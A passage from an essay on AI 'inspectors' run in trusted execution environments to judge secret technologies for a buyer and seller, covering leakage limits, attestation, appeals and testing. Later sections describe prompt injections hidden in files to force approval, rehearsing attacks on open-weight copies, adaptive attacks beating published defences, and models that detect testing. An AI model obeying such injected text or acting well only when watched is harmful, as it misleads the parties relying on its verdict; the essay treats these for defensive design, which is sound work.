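The prototype deals with this by checking private instructions before running them on any data. In its example plan, an AI company wants to monitor a customer's chats for certain dangers. The customer has read the company's published policy on what it looks for, but can't see the exact monitoring prompts. First, a model compares those prompts with the policy and outputs VALID or INVALID. If it outputs INVALID, nothing else runs. Otherwise, the model applies the prompts to the chats. Code then scans the results for personal data and requires them to cover a minimum number of people, and the company sees them only if they pass a further policy check.

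In a sale, the published policy might allow the buyer's annex to state costs, volumes and equipment, but forbid it from naming an ingredient or technique or making the value depend on one. The line about vanadium would then fail at the first step.

A determined buyer can get around this check. It relies on a model's judgement of a piece of writing, so if the model is open-weight, the buyer can privately try different wordings until one passes. Shumailov and colleagues raise a similar concern about open models, which anyone can probe offline for inputs that fool them.

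A buyer could also disguise its search for the secret as an ordinary fact. For example, its annex might list pipes that only one solvent corrodes. The inspector needs to know about the pipes if they are real, but if the buyer invented them, a no from the inspector hints that the seller uses that solvent. The inspector can't tell from the annex whether the pipes are real, but it could ask for purchase records, which the seller wouldn't see. The trick is also risky for the buyer, because a valuation based on imaginary pipes may lead it to reject a method it should have bought.

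A stricter design would limit the buyer's annex to a form with numbers and a list of equipment, and keep the annex out of the step where the inspector reads the seller's files. The buyer then couldn't steer what the inspector looks for, but the form might leave out something that matters to this particular buyer.

### Why not let each side write its own instructions?

It would be simpler to skip the shared text and let each side send its own instructions, leaving the inspector to balance them. Economists call this arrangement common agency, after Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986).

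Bernheim and Whinston modeled several principals who each separately offer one agent payments that depend on the results. Each principal designs its offer to serve only its own interests, and the agent responds to all the offers together. They showed that the principals get the agent's eventual action at the lowest possible total cost, but that it is usually not the action they would have chosen together. The exception is when principals acting together could do as well as if they could watch everything the agent did, for example because the agent doesn't mind risk.

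An inspector doesn't work for pay, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But separate instructions have a similar effect, because each side gains by swaying the verdict in its own favor and ignores the harm to the other. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how both can lose.

The method on sale for 4 million has a 0.3 chance of being worth 10 million and a 0.5 chance of being worth 2 million. Each side can write neutral or slanted instructions. The table shows average gains in millions, with the buyer's first. For the seller, I count only the price it receives.

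| | Seller writes neutral instructions | Seller writes slanted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer writes neutral instructions | 1.80 and 1.20 | 1.60 and 1.60 |
| Buyer writes slanted instructions | 2.10 and 0.90 | 1.71 and 1.14 |

With neutral instructions on both sides, only the 10-million method sells. The buyer gains 1.80, as it did with a perfectly accurate inspector, and the seller gets 0.3 × 4 = 1.20.

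Suppose only the seller slants the instructions, and the inspector then also passes a fifth of the methods worth 2 million. These make up 10% of all cases. In each, the buyer loses 2 million and the seller collects another 4 million.

Suppose only the buyer slants the instructions, so that the inspector undervalues everything and rejects even the good method at 4 million. The seller cuts the price to 3 million and the sale goes through. The buyer now gains 0.3 × 7 = 2.10 million, and the seller gets 0.3 × 3 = 0.90 million.

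If both parties slant their instructions, suppose the slants roughly cancel out, but the contradictions leave the inspector unsure about one good method in twenty, and that sale falls through. Each party's gain is then 5% lower than with neutral instructions.

The buyer does better by slanting the inspector's instructions, whether the seller stays neutral (2.10 against 1.80) or slants too (1.71 against 1.60). The same is true for the seller. So both slant, and both end up worse off than if neither had. They could solve this prisoner's dilemma with a plan that neither can change without the other's signature. A promise to stay neutral wouldn't be enough, because each side would gain by breaking it.

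Private annexes bring back part of the problem, because a buyer can use one to exaggerate its costs and get a lower price. A policy check can reject slanted instructions, but it can't detect this exaggeration.

### A short plan for the 4-million method

In a plan for this sale, the public question might be whether the method is worth more than 4 million to the buyer over ten years. The parties would name an open-weight model and identify it by the hash of its file. The buyer's annex could contain only figures and an equipment list, and the seller's only a list of names to keep secret.

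| Step | Carried out by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code | Compares every file and both annexes with the signed hashes, and stops if any differs |
| 2 | Model | Checks both annexes against the policy, and stops if either breaks it |
| 3 | Model | Reads the seller's files, without the annexes, and estimates the energy saved, the equipment needed and the materials that the method damages |
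| 4 | Model | Compares this list of needs and damage with the buyer's equipment, and lists what the buyer must buy or replace |
| 5 | Code | Calculates a range for the value, using the buyer's figures |
| 6 | Code | Answers "yes" if the whole range is above 4 million, "no" if none of it is, and "unsure" otherwise |
| 7 | Model | Writes a warning about serious defects, which stays sealed until the buyer has paid |
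| 8 | Code | Removes the seller's listed names from the warning, releases the one-word answer and erases everything else |

Suppose the buyer spends 6 million a year on energy, and the model estimates in step 3 that the method would save 16% to 24% of that. Over ten years, the savings would be 9.6 to 14.4 million, ignoring interest. The buyer would need to spend 2 million on new equipment and, because the solvent is corrosive, 3 million on new pipes. The method is therefore worth 4.6 to 9.4 million, and the answer is yes. If the low estimate were 12%, the bottom of the range would fall to 2.2 million and the answer would be "unsure".

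The model never does the final arithmetic, and the step that reads the secret gets no information about the buyer's money. A mistake in step 3 would still affect the answer, even if the code after it is exact.

### What the plan leaves out

Even a much longer plan would miss things. Most of the test data might come from a furnace half the size of the buyer's. A third company might own a patent on one stage of the process. The folder might contain a second, better method that the seller never meant to offer. In an ordinary deal, someone would phone the other party about the problem, or a court would resolve it later. The inspector can't phone anyone, and it can't testify after erasure.

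The plan could require the inspector to stop whenever it meets something unexpected. That rule is predictable but not neutral, because the owner of a 10-million method could lose a 4-million sale over one odd file.

Alternatively, the inspector could pause while the parties amend the plan. They would need to know what the problem was, but "the process depends on another company's patent" would be a strong hint about the secret, since patents are public. A short list of agreed messages, such as "missing test data" or "rights in doubt", would reveal less.

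The last option is to let the inspector use its judgement. Shumailov and colleagues would prefer the parties to agree on everything, but they accept that a trusted party might sometimes need limited authority, for instance to decide which queries to run. They add that the parties have to balance this flexibility against transparency and control. Under the plan above, the inspector might choose which files to open and how to adjust for a smaller furnace, but never which question to answer or what to release.

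Anthropic draws a similar line for its own models. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants them to behave, generally favours judgement over fixed rules because rules fail to anticipate every situation. It makes exceptions where errors are so serious that predictability matters most, where the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. The last exception clearly fits an inspector, since the seller wrote most of what the inspector reads.

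### The developer as a third author

When the plan doesn't cover a situation, the model relies on its training, so the company that trained it has also written some of the instructions. Anthropic says that its constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI says it wants its models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation.

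Both documents rank the people a model serves. Anthropic calls those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and on whose behalf it acts, "principals". They are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should usually trust them in that order, though not strictly. It should consider other people's interests but not take instructions from them. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Claude should treat instructions contained in a document as information.

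OpenAI's order is much the same. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what both allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

OpenAI's models also have obligations to people they aren't working for. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several examples from the new version. If a user who has privately mentioned her pregnancy asks for an email to colleagues about changing restaurants, the model should mention only dietary restrictions. It should also leave a friend's recent sobriety out of his birthday invitation. If an airline waives a 150-dollar fee only for bereaved passengers, the model may not invent a death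 in the family to save the user money.

These rankings don't suit an inspector well because its two clients are supposed to be equals. If the buyer writes the prompt and the seller uploads the files, the buyer is a principal and the seller is just a source of documents. The inspector would work for the buyer, though it would still owe the seller honesty and some discretion. If the seller sets up the system and the buyer only asks a question, the seller becomes the operator and has more authority than the buyer.

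The parties can avoid most of this by putting the jointly signed text where the operator's instructions normally go, and by treating the files and annexes as information rather than instructions. Neither side can then outrank the other by writing to the model separately.

An operator can't change all of the inspector's rules. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates "root-level" rules from defaults that developers or users can override, so the buyer and seller can change only the defaults. Anthropic wants Claude to side with the operator in most conflicts with a user, but not by withholding information in ways that damage the user's interests.

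If the inspector regards the buyer as its user, keeping quiet about a corrosive solvent might count as working against that user. The inspector could then refuse to answer or try to hint at the problem. To make this less likely, the public part of its instructions should state that the buyer knows what kind of information the inspector will withhold and has agreed to it.

The toxic gas case is harder because the sample plan doesn't cover danger to the people living near the factory, but Anthropic wants Claude to give basic safety information whenever there is a risk to human life, whatever the operator says. The code in step 8 would block a warning. The model might then refuse to take part, and the session would end without a verdict. That may well be better than a yes with no warning, but it would be the developer's decision, and neither party would have agreed to it.

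The parties can't predict exactly what a model will do by reading these documents. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. OpenAI has said that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. An open-weight model also has tendencies from its training, whether or not its developer has published any rules. The parties have to look for these tendencies in trial sessions, especially in cases their plan doesn't cover.

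The developer can also revise its rules. OpenAI released the October version of the Model Spec ten weeks after its previous update on 18 August, according to Infobae. If a company serves the inspector's model over the internet, the inspector's behaviour could change between the signing and the session, which wouldn't happen with a downloaded model.

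## How much the verdict may say

As long as the hardware stays secure, the inspector can benefit the buyer or harm the seller only through its verdict. A longer verdict usually helps the buyer more but also exposes more of the seller's secret, so the signed plan has to set how much the verdict may disclose.

### Counting bits

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a verdict can reveal. Call the secret S and the verdict V, and suppose the filter lets through only k possible verdicts. Then

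I(S; V) ≤ H(V) ≤ log₂ k

I(S; V) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which the verdict reduces the buyer's uncertainty about the secret. H(V) is the entropy of the verdict, which measures how hard the verdict is to predict. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the k possible verdicts, where p is each verdict's probability, and it reaches log₂ k only when all k are equally likely. Over N sessions, the verdicts can reveal at most N log₂ k bits about the secret.

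The 4-million method has three possible values, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A yes-or-no verdict on it carries about 0.88 bits, while a verdict with one grade for each value carries about 1.49 bits.

If the price is fixed at 4 million, the extra 0.6 bits are useless to the buyer. With or without them, it buys only the 10-million method, for an average gain of 1.8 million. The extra bits become useful when the price can change, for example if the seller responds to a rejection by asking for 1.5 million. After a plain no, the buyer still refuses. With three grades, it also buys in the half of all cases where the method is worth 2 million, which raises its average gain by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 million and the seller's average revenue by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 million.

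How much the verdict may reveal depends on who sees the grade. In Rowstron's system, the discloser countersigns every answer and so learns it too. A seller who knows that the method is worth 2 million to this buyer can ask for 1.9 million instead of 1.5 million, and most of the buyer's extra gain disappears.

The ceiling holds whatever the model does, even if one side has trained it to use an ordinary yes as a hidden signal, because simple code filters its answers. But k has to include everything the buyer can observe, including how long an answer takes. Rowstron's inspector has four possible answers, so each can carry 2 bits rather than 1. When Rowstron audited his own code, six simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds, and a buyer who timed the answers could guess how much the inspector had to read. If the buyer can tell 16 different delays apart, a yes or no can carry log₂ 32 =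 5 bits. Rowstron suggests giving every answer after the same delay, such as 20 minutes, though his prototype doesn't do this. Duddu and He make their model generate the same number of tokens every time and discard the padding.

### Twenty questions

A series of yes-or-no verdicts can reveal a whole secret, because twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities. Suppose the secret is a recipe with 100 possible temperatures, 100 possible durations and 100 possible proportions of an additive, which makes a million possible recipes. The buyer numbers them, asks whether the seller's is in the first half of the list, and halves the remaining list with each further question. After twenty answers, the buyer has the recipe.

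No sensible seller would sign a plan containing such questions, but a buyer could ask them indirectly. It could ask the approved question, whether the method is worth more than 4 million, in several sessions and change the equipment list in its private annex each time. If the answer is yes with a furnace that reaches 900 degrees and no with one that reaches 800, the method probably needs a temperature between the two. The plan could prevent this by fixing one annex for all sessions about the same secret.

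Rowstron's example cap of 40 questions limits a session to 80 bits, too few to extract a 256-bit cryptographic key. But four sessions would allow up to 320 bits, and the buyer can combine the answers. The seller has to track the total because the inspector has no memory of earlier sessions.

Ordinary audits also use up the allowance. Rowstron's receiver is itself an AI agent, which breaks a broad question into many narrow ones. For each of the 21 papers he tested, it needed between 23 and 54 narrow questions to settle five broad ones, and seven of the audits took more than 40. The agent can learn a lot of detail this way, even from one-word answers. When Rowstron audited an early version of his own system against a draft of his paper, the agent used such answers to work out that the code lacked the cap on questions and the minimum number of steps for the inspector that the draft described.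 Such detail is as useful to a receiver trying to copy the code as to one checking a claim.

The parties can restrict the subject of the questions as well as their number. Rowstron suggests letting the discloser approve each question before the inspector answers it. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a similar limit for AI companies that monitor customers' chats, in which the system never runs a query outside the signed scope.

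### One bit can be enough

Even a few bits can cause the seller a large loss. If the buyer is hesitating between two catalysts, answering "Does the method use vanadium?" gives away the whole secret. A longer disclosure, such as eighty bits of the seller's old invoice numbers, may be worth nothing to anyone.

Suppose that before the session the buyer's best guess at the secret is right with probability p, so no candidate is likelier than p. For any particular verdict, the chance that the inspector gives it and the buyer's new best guess is right is also at most p. If there are k possible verdicts, adding up these chances shows that the buyer's chance of guessing right afterwards is at most kp. A yes or no can therefore at most double it. Doubling takes a buyer with a million equally likely recipes from one chance in a million to two, and a buyer with two equally likely recipes from a half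 to certainty. The harm depends on how much the buyer already knew, which the seller usually can't find out.

Just knowing that something works can also be valuable. In the appendix to their paper on NDAI agreements, Stephenson and colleagues argue that merely announcing the Manhattan Project's controlled chain reaction would have steered rival atomic bomb programmes away from dead ends.

The same could happen with the 4-million method. Suppose the buyer could try to develop its own version for 2.8 million, with a 90% chance of success if a 10-million method is possible at all. Before the session, the buyer puts the chance that such a method is possible at 0.3, so the research would bring in 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 − 2.8 = −0.1 million on average, and it doesn't try. After a yes, the research would bring in 0.9 × 10 − 2.8 = 6.2 million on average, against 6 million from buying the method, so the buyer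 turns the seller down and tries to develop its own.

The seller can prevent this by making the sale automatic, as Stephenson and colleagues do. The buyer puts up the money in advance and a yes completes the sale, so the buyer can't learn the verdict and then leave without paying. Some information still leaks, because a no gives the buyer some idea of which approaches fail. This remedy doesn't apply to a safety audit, which involves no sale.

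### The elephant and the forklift

Short answers are risky for the buyer too. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the item on offer can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little gasoline. The buyer pays and gets an elephant. The proof was true, but the buyer hadn't thought to ask whether the item reacts badly to emotional neglect or drinks 40 gallons of water a day.

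One argument for using an inspector that sees the hidden item, rather than cryptography that proves selected properties of it, is that an inspector that knows what the item is has a better idea of what to check. But this only helps if the plan lets the inspector use what it sees. If the signed question is whether the method cuts energy use by 15%, the inspector has to say yes to a method that does so, even if it also ruins the pipes.

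Combining a broad question with a short answer is therefore better. "Is the method worth more than 4 million to the buyer?" covers energy, pipes, patents and anything else the inspector notices, and the answer is still at most one bit. The seller often gives away less than with a narrow question, because a "no" could have many causes.

Broad questions are harder to answer consistently. Rowstron repeated his 21 audits with the wrong paper attached to each. Two of the five questions asked whether the code and its results matched the paper, and all 42 answers were correctly no. The other three asked only about the code: whether it was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Those answers shouldn't have changed, but 18 of the 63 did, or 29%. (Rowstron says less than 20%, which fits only if the first two questions are included.)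 He thought most of the changed answers were borderline cases. A question about value will produce many borderline cases when the value is close to the price.

The parties could also lengthen the verdict slightly. Suppose every "no" comes with one of four reasons: too little saved, unsuitable equipment, weak evidence or unclear rights. The verdict then has five possible values and carries at most about 2.3 bits. More important than the low count, the seller can read all five values before signing and work out what the buyer would learn from each, which it can't do with free text.

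### Letting the inspector write sentences

Some receivers need more than a verdict chosen from a list. Evaluators looking for suppressed capabilities in an AI model, for instance, need to study its internal computations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes keeping the model's raw parameters hidden and giving evaluators selected signals through a controlled output pipeline that limits what anyone could extract.

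Duddu and He built and tested a system that releases free text. It runs an open-weight model inside a TEE and adds two defences against leaks.

The first is latent adversarial training, which makes the model less likely to repeat protected items word for word. During training, an adversary looks for the small change δ to the model's internal activations h that does most to provoke a leak. The training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise, on average,

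max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [−log(1 − P_θ(leak | h + δ))] + β · KL(P_θ ‖ P_θ₀)

The first term is large if the model would probably leak under the worst permitted change. The second, weighted by β, penalises the model for behaving differently from the original, θ₀, so that it stays useful.

The second defence is a separate model that checks every answer for protected information, including paraphrases, and rewrites the answer to remove any it finds.

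Duddu and He tried the system on three tasks:

- Answering questions about one party's private document.
- Comparing several parties' private sets of texts, and revealing only which categories all the sets share.
- Answering questions from a private database of 1,000 passages.

The attacks targeted three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adversarial queries used known tricks for making models break their rules, such as filling the prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour. Indirect queries asked the model to describe a protected item or spell it out. The table gives the share of outputs that leaked, before and after adding the defences, as a range across the three models.

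| Task | Attack | Leaks word for word | Leaks in any form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Adversarial | 57–100% → 1% | 59–100% → 1–3% |
| Document | Indirect | 22–63% → 1–5% | 49–66% → 2–5% |
| Sets | Adversarial | 49–100% → 2–4% | 49–100% → 2–4% |
| Sets | Indirect | 15–64% → 3–4% | 15–64% → 3–4% |
| Database | Adversarial | 79–100% → 0–3% | 80–100% → 0–3% |
| Database | Indirect | 61–100% → 1–5% | 67–100% → 1–5% |

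The improvement is large, and much of it comes from the output check. On the database task, the training alone raised one model's word-for-word leaks under indirect queries from 61% to 89%, and the check then reduced them to 5%.

The loss of usefulness was mostly small. Accuracy on general knowledge and common-sense questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Scores on the three tasks stayed close to the original, except that one model's score for comparing sets fell from 0.78 to 0.64 out of 1.

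Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible, but a seller with one valuable secret might disagree. If each of 40 hostile queries has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

Their threat model also excludes side-channel attacks on the TEE, which matter in a sale, and the defences protect only items someone has marked in advance. In the tests, software marked names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. Duddu and He concede that their figures are a lower bound, because they don't count leaks of anything the software missed. A solvent or a furnace temperature would have no protection unless the seller marked it.

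They also dropped every question whose correct answer overlapped with a protected item. This kept the two measurements from interfering with each other, but it removed the inspector's hardest case, where the buyer needs the same information the seller needs to hide.

### Challenging a wrong verdict

*Auditor in a box*, which describes the open-source prototype built around jointly signed plans, keeps any dispute over whether the inspector made a mistake inside the TEE, because opening the files to prove the mistake would expose the secret that the inspection is meant to protect.

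The prototype's appeals are for false alarms, such as when a monitor wrongly flags a harmless chat. If an alarm is false, the reasoning goes, there must be some evidence that would show it. The flagged party has a limited time to supply that evidence in one of two forms:

- A minimal correction to the data. If a typing error set off the alarm, the party corrects it and the model runs again.
- A second question under a different prompt. If the alarm was about a public figure, this might establish that the name actually belongs to an internal product.

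The model evaluates both inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) under signed prompts. The flagged party can't use an appeal to smuggle data out, and the other party can't use it to widen the search.

A dishonest party could keep appealing with small changes until one appeal succeeded. To discourage this, the prototype's builders propose a public log that allows new entries but no edits. It records rejected queries, appeals and their outcomes, but not the raw data. When an appeal succeeds, a model inside the TEE adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name". Readers of the log could then distinguish an honest party's occasional quick corrections from a cheat's repeated failures.

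The summary is a weak point because four words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry about 40 bits (4 × log₂ 1,000), as much information as forty yes-or-no verdicts. A fixed list of summaries would mostly solve this. The design's builders say that nobody determined to break its guarantees has tested it yet.

*Auditor in a box* claims that this process can resolve basically any dispute. That is plausible for a dispute about whose name appears in a chat, but less so for an estimate of value. Suppose the inspector expects the method to save between 12% and 24% of the buyer's energy, and so answers "unsure". If it misread a unit or overlooked a test, the seller can point to the page that shows the error. But there may be no document that proves the inspector wrong if it gave little weight to results from a small furnace, and two good engineers could disagree about how much weight those results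 deserve.

Appeals about value would also favour the seller. The seller knows the files, and in Rowstron's design only the discloser can decrypt the log of the inspector's reasoning, so the seller can spot a mistaken no but the buyer can't tell when a yes is mistaken. Suppose the inspector wrongly passes a 2-million method one time in ten, and the seller may ask for up to three fresh runs after a no. If the runs are independent, the method passes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Giving the buyer the log wouldn't help, because the log describes the secret. Even giving it to the seller is a problem if the inspector has used the buyer's private figures, since the log may include them.

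Limiting appeals to errors of fact and setting the number of runs in advance would be fairer. If the inspector always runs three times and the majority answer stands, it wrongly passes the 2-million method with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The real improvement would be smaller, because runs of the same model make many of the same mistakes.

The buyer can also check a yes after the sale by using the method and reading its own energy bills. The plan could make part of the 4 million due only then. A seller who loses the sale to a mistaken no can't check the verdict this way, because the buyer never uses the method.

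## How each side checks which inspector is running

The signed plan protects nobody if the machine is running something else. Whoever controls the machine could load a more generous model, or code that copies the files before judging them.

Each side needs assurance that the agreed model is running, that it judges well and fairly, and that nothing survives the session. Attestation, the hardware-signed statement of which code is in a TEE, mostly settles the first. It also helps with the third, because the parties can see that the attested code saves nothing. It doesn't help with the second, because it identifies the model without showing how well the model judges. *Auditor in a box* treats the first as a problem of software engineering and security, and the second as a problem of whether the model does what people expect of it.

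### Attestation, step by step

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure in detail for safety tests of AI models. In a sale it would go like this:

1. Each party works out the fingerprints it expects. It hashes the model's weights, the prompts, the code and the settings named in the signed plan. It also compiles the surrounding software from public source code and hashes the result. This requires reproducible builds, meaning that everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Without them, a party can tell that some fixed program is running but not which one.

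2. The machine starts, and each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The firmware hashes the operating system, which hashes the inspector's program, which hashes the weights and prompts. Each result goes into a running total, mᵢ = Hash(mᵢ₋₁, Hash(layer i)), so a change to any layer changes the final value M.

3. The TEE creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The private key stays inside, and the public key, pk, goes into the report.

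4. Each party sends its own nonce, a fresh random number.

5. The hardware signs everything together: σ = Sign_sk(M, pk, nonce).

6. Each party checks the signature against the chipmaker's published certificates, looks for its own nonce, rejects outdated firmware, and compares M with the value it expected.

7. If everything matches, the seller encrypts the files with pk and sends them.

The session key in step 3 prevents the host from showing the seller a genuine report from a trustworthy machine and then sending the files to a different one.

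Neither party has to take the other's word for the result. A party without engineers can ask someone else to do the rebuilding. Every honest rebuilder gets the same value, so a single published mismatch exposes a substitution. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which a key service holds the key to the encrypted files and releases it only to a program with the right attestation.

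These checks depend on the chipmaker. Its lowest-level firmware is closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it, and anyone who stole the keys behind its certificates could forge reports. Trask and colleagues find the closed firmware tolerable because it is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target one victim. They say a TEE still requires some trust, but the host and the chipmaker would have to collude to break the TEE's protections.

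That reasoning is weaker against a host who can physically tamper with the machine. FAR.AI's workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) notes that TEEs typically offer only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Neither the buyer nor the seller should therefore host the machine, and a third party with no stake in the sale should keep it under guard.

For treaties between rival states, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* avoids relying on any single vendor's trusted execution environment (TEE), because a vendor may be unable to resist its own government or a foreign one. That precaution is probably excessive when the secret is a furnace method.

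| Who needs to know | What they need to know | What shows it | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The agreed model, prompts and code are running | An attestation that matches the signed plan | The chipmaker, its keys and the machine's physical safety |
| Both | The code does what the plan describes | Reading the source code and rebuilding it | Closed parts, and bugs that nobody has noticed |
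| Buyer | Bad methods rarely pass | Tests on bad methods | That the real files resemble the tests |
| Seller | Good methods rarely fail | Tests on good methods | That the real files resemble the tests |
| Buyer | The seller will deliver what the inspector read | Signed hashes of the files | That the files are truthful |
| Both | Only the verdict gets out | The attested output filter | That timing and hardware leak nothing |
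| Both | Nothing survives the session | Attested code that saves nothing, and destruction of the memory key | That nobody made a copy by another route |

### Sixty bad methods

The parties can test the inspector's judgment on methods whose value they already know. The buyer can use its past purchases, including the ones it regrets, and the seller can use projects it abandoned and methods it has already sold.

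Before the two sides agree on the model and prompts, each encrypts its test cases and publishes their hashes. Neither side can then tune the inspector to the other's cases or swap a case later. The inspector judges all the cases in a trusted execution environment (TEE) under the real plan. Afterwards, the parties reveal the true values and count the inspector's mistakes. They should agree in advance what to do if they disagree about a true value.

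The buyer will mostly want to test the inspector with bad methods, because it loses money if the inspector wrongly approves one. The seller needs to add good methods, since an inspector that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the buyer's cases. To test fairness, they can submit the same method twice, varying only the seller's name or the sales language, and see whether the verdict changes.

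Suppose the inspector passes bad methods at an unknown rate p. The chance that it correctly rejects n independent bad methods in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does reject all n, the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3.00. Sixty trials without a mistake therefore give an upper bound of 5%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. If one bad method in the sixty goes undetected, the bound rises to 7.7%.

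For the method on sale at 4 million, a false-pass rate of 5% would cost the buyer only 0.05 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 4) = 0.09 million on average, reducing its expected gain from 1.80 to 1.71 million. But bad methods are more common than good ones here, so even if the inspector passes every good method, about 10% of the methods it passes (0.035 ÷ 0.335) would be bad. A buyer told that the inspector is "95% reliable" might expect only 5%.

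### When the 5% doesn't carry over

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is hard to learn much from tests about settings other than those tested. The 3/n bound has the same problem because it applies only to cases drawn from the same source as the tests, and the real method may not be such a case.

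Sixty cases can also amount to fewer than sixty independent trials. Few companies have bought sixty manufacturing methods, so the buyer may be tempted to take six and rewrite each ten times. If the inspector understands a method equally well in every version, the sixty cases count as only six trials, and the bound is 39%.

Methods of known value also tend to be old. The model may recall from its training how they turned out, which won't help it judge a secret. Unpublished failures make better tests, if either side is willing to share them.

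Some models can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this weakens what evaluators can conclude, even when the model doesn't mention its suspicion in its written reasoning. The parties could put the real files in the same format as the sealed cases and run all 61 in random order, each from a fresh start. An inspector that behaves well only in tests would then have trouble telling which files are real. This wouldn't help if the real files were much longer or messier than the sealed cases.

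After any change to the model or the prompts, the parties have to start testing again. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer could have one version tested and deploy another. Attestation addresses this risk because the parties can require the same M in the tests and in the session. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to AI products. A TEE runs the tests, and a public registry holds the attested results so that users can check whether a system is the one that passed.

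The most serious problem is that the seller chooses what to submit. A 5% false-pass rate is an average over methods that nobody prepared with this inspector in mind.

### Rehearsing against an identical copy

Open weights let both parties run as many tests as they like, but they also let the seller test files before submitting them. The seller can write twenty versions of the files for a worthless method and try each on its own copy of the inspector. If each version independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The seller can then submit a version that passed.

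Attestation makes this easier, since it assures the seller that the inspector in the session is the one it practised on.

In the short plan for the 4-million method, the step that reads the seller's files is never given the buyer's annex. The seller therefore knows every input to that step and can rehearse it exactly. The seller has to guess only the buyer's figures.

If the inspector's weights are closed, the seller can't practise on a private copy, but neither side can examine the model, and both have to rely on the company that owns it. If the same model is also available as a public service, the seller can still practise there, though the company might notice twenty near-identical uploads about one furnace.

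I would still start with open weights for an ordinary sale, because a buyer can do more about rehearsal than about a model it has no way to study.

### Instructions hidden in the files

A seller could hide text in the files that tells the inspector to approve the method. This attack is called a prompt injection.

People have already tried this on AI reviewers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions for AI tools to give positive reviews in 17 research papers, some in white text or tiny print.

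According to *Auditor in a box*, an injection rarely works reliably at the first attempt, so the attacker has to practise, and an open-weight copy lets them do so. Practice seems to help a lot. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against injections and similar tricks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Newer models may resist better, but a figure from a defence's own inventors isn't good evidence that the defence will hold.

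The simplest precaution is to use code to convert the files to plain text and remove anything a human reader couldn't see. The plan can also make the reading step fill in a form with numbers and fixed choices. A successful injection could still inflate the estimated energy savings, but it couldn't pass a message to the later steps.

As a further defence, *Auditor in a box* suggests approving several interchangeable models and having the TEE pick one at random when the session starts. If the seller's file fools only one model in five, its chance of success falls to 20%. However, the same tricks may work on models trained on similar data, and every candidate has to pass the sealed cases separately.

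Each side could also run its own secret filter on the material before the model reads it. The seller can't rehearse against a filter it has never seen. The proposal limits these filters to reading the files and returning very little, but a buyer could still use one to test for vanadium, just as it could with a private annex. A policy check on the filter would again rely on a model's judgement.

Penalties may do more than any of these, because a successful injection leaves evidence. After a yes, the buyer receives the files that the inspector read, and the signed hashes prove they are the same. The buyer can take its time searching them for hidden text, and sue if it finds any. Cankaya, writing about treaty violations, borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A worthless method brings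 its seller 4 million. If the buyer would find the injection half the time, getting caught has to cost the seller more than 8 million, which is roughly a full refund plus the same amount in damages.

This works for hidden instructions, which are hard to explain innocently. It works less well against a seller who merely rewrote an honest-sounding summary twenty times. Buecheler and colleagues found that a single promotional sentence, which no court would call fraud, was enough to sway the shopping models they tested.

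### The Google DeepMind pilot

A third possibility is to run a closed model inside a TEE, so that the buyer and seller don't see the weights and the model's owner doesn't see the files. Google DeepMind announced a pilot of a similar setup on 27 August 2026.

The pilot was about safety testing. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a model that has seen its test questions to a student who has seen the exam. Evaluators usually have to send their questions to the company that owns the model, and they can't be sure the questions will stay out of its training data. The company doesn't want to hand over the model's weights.

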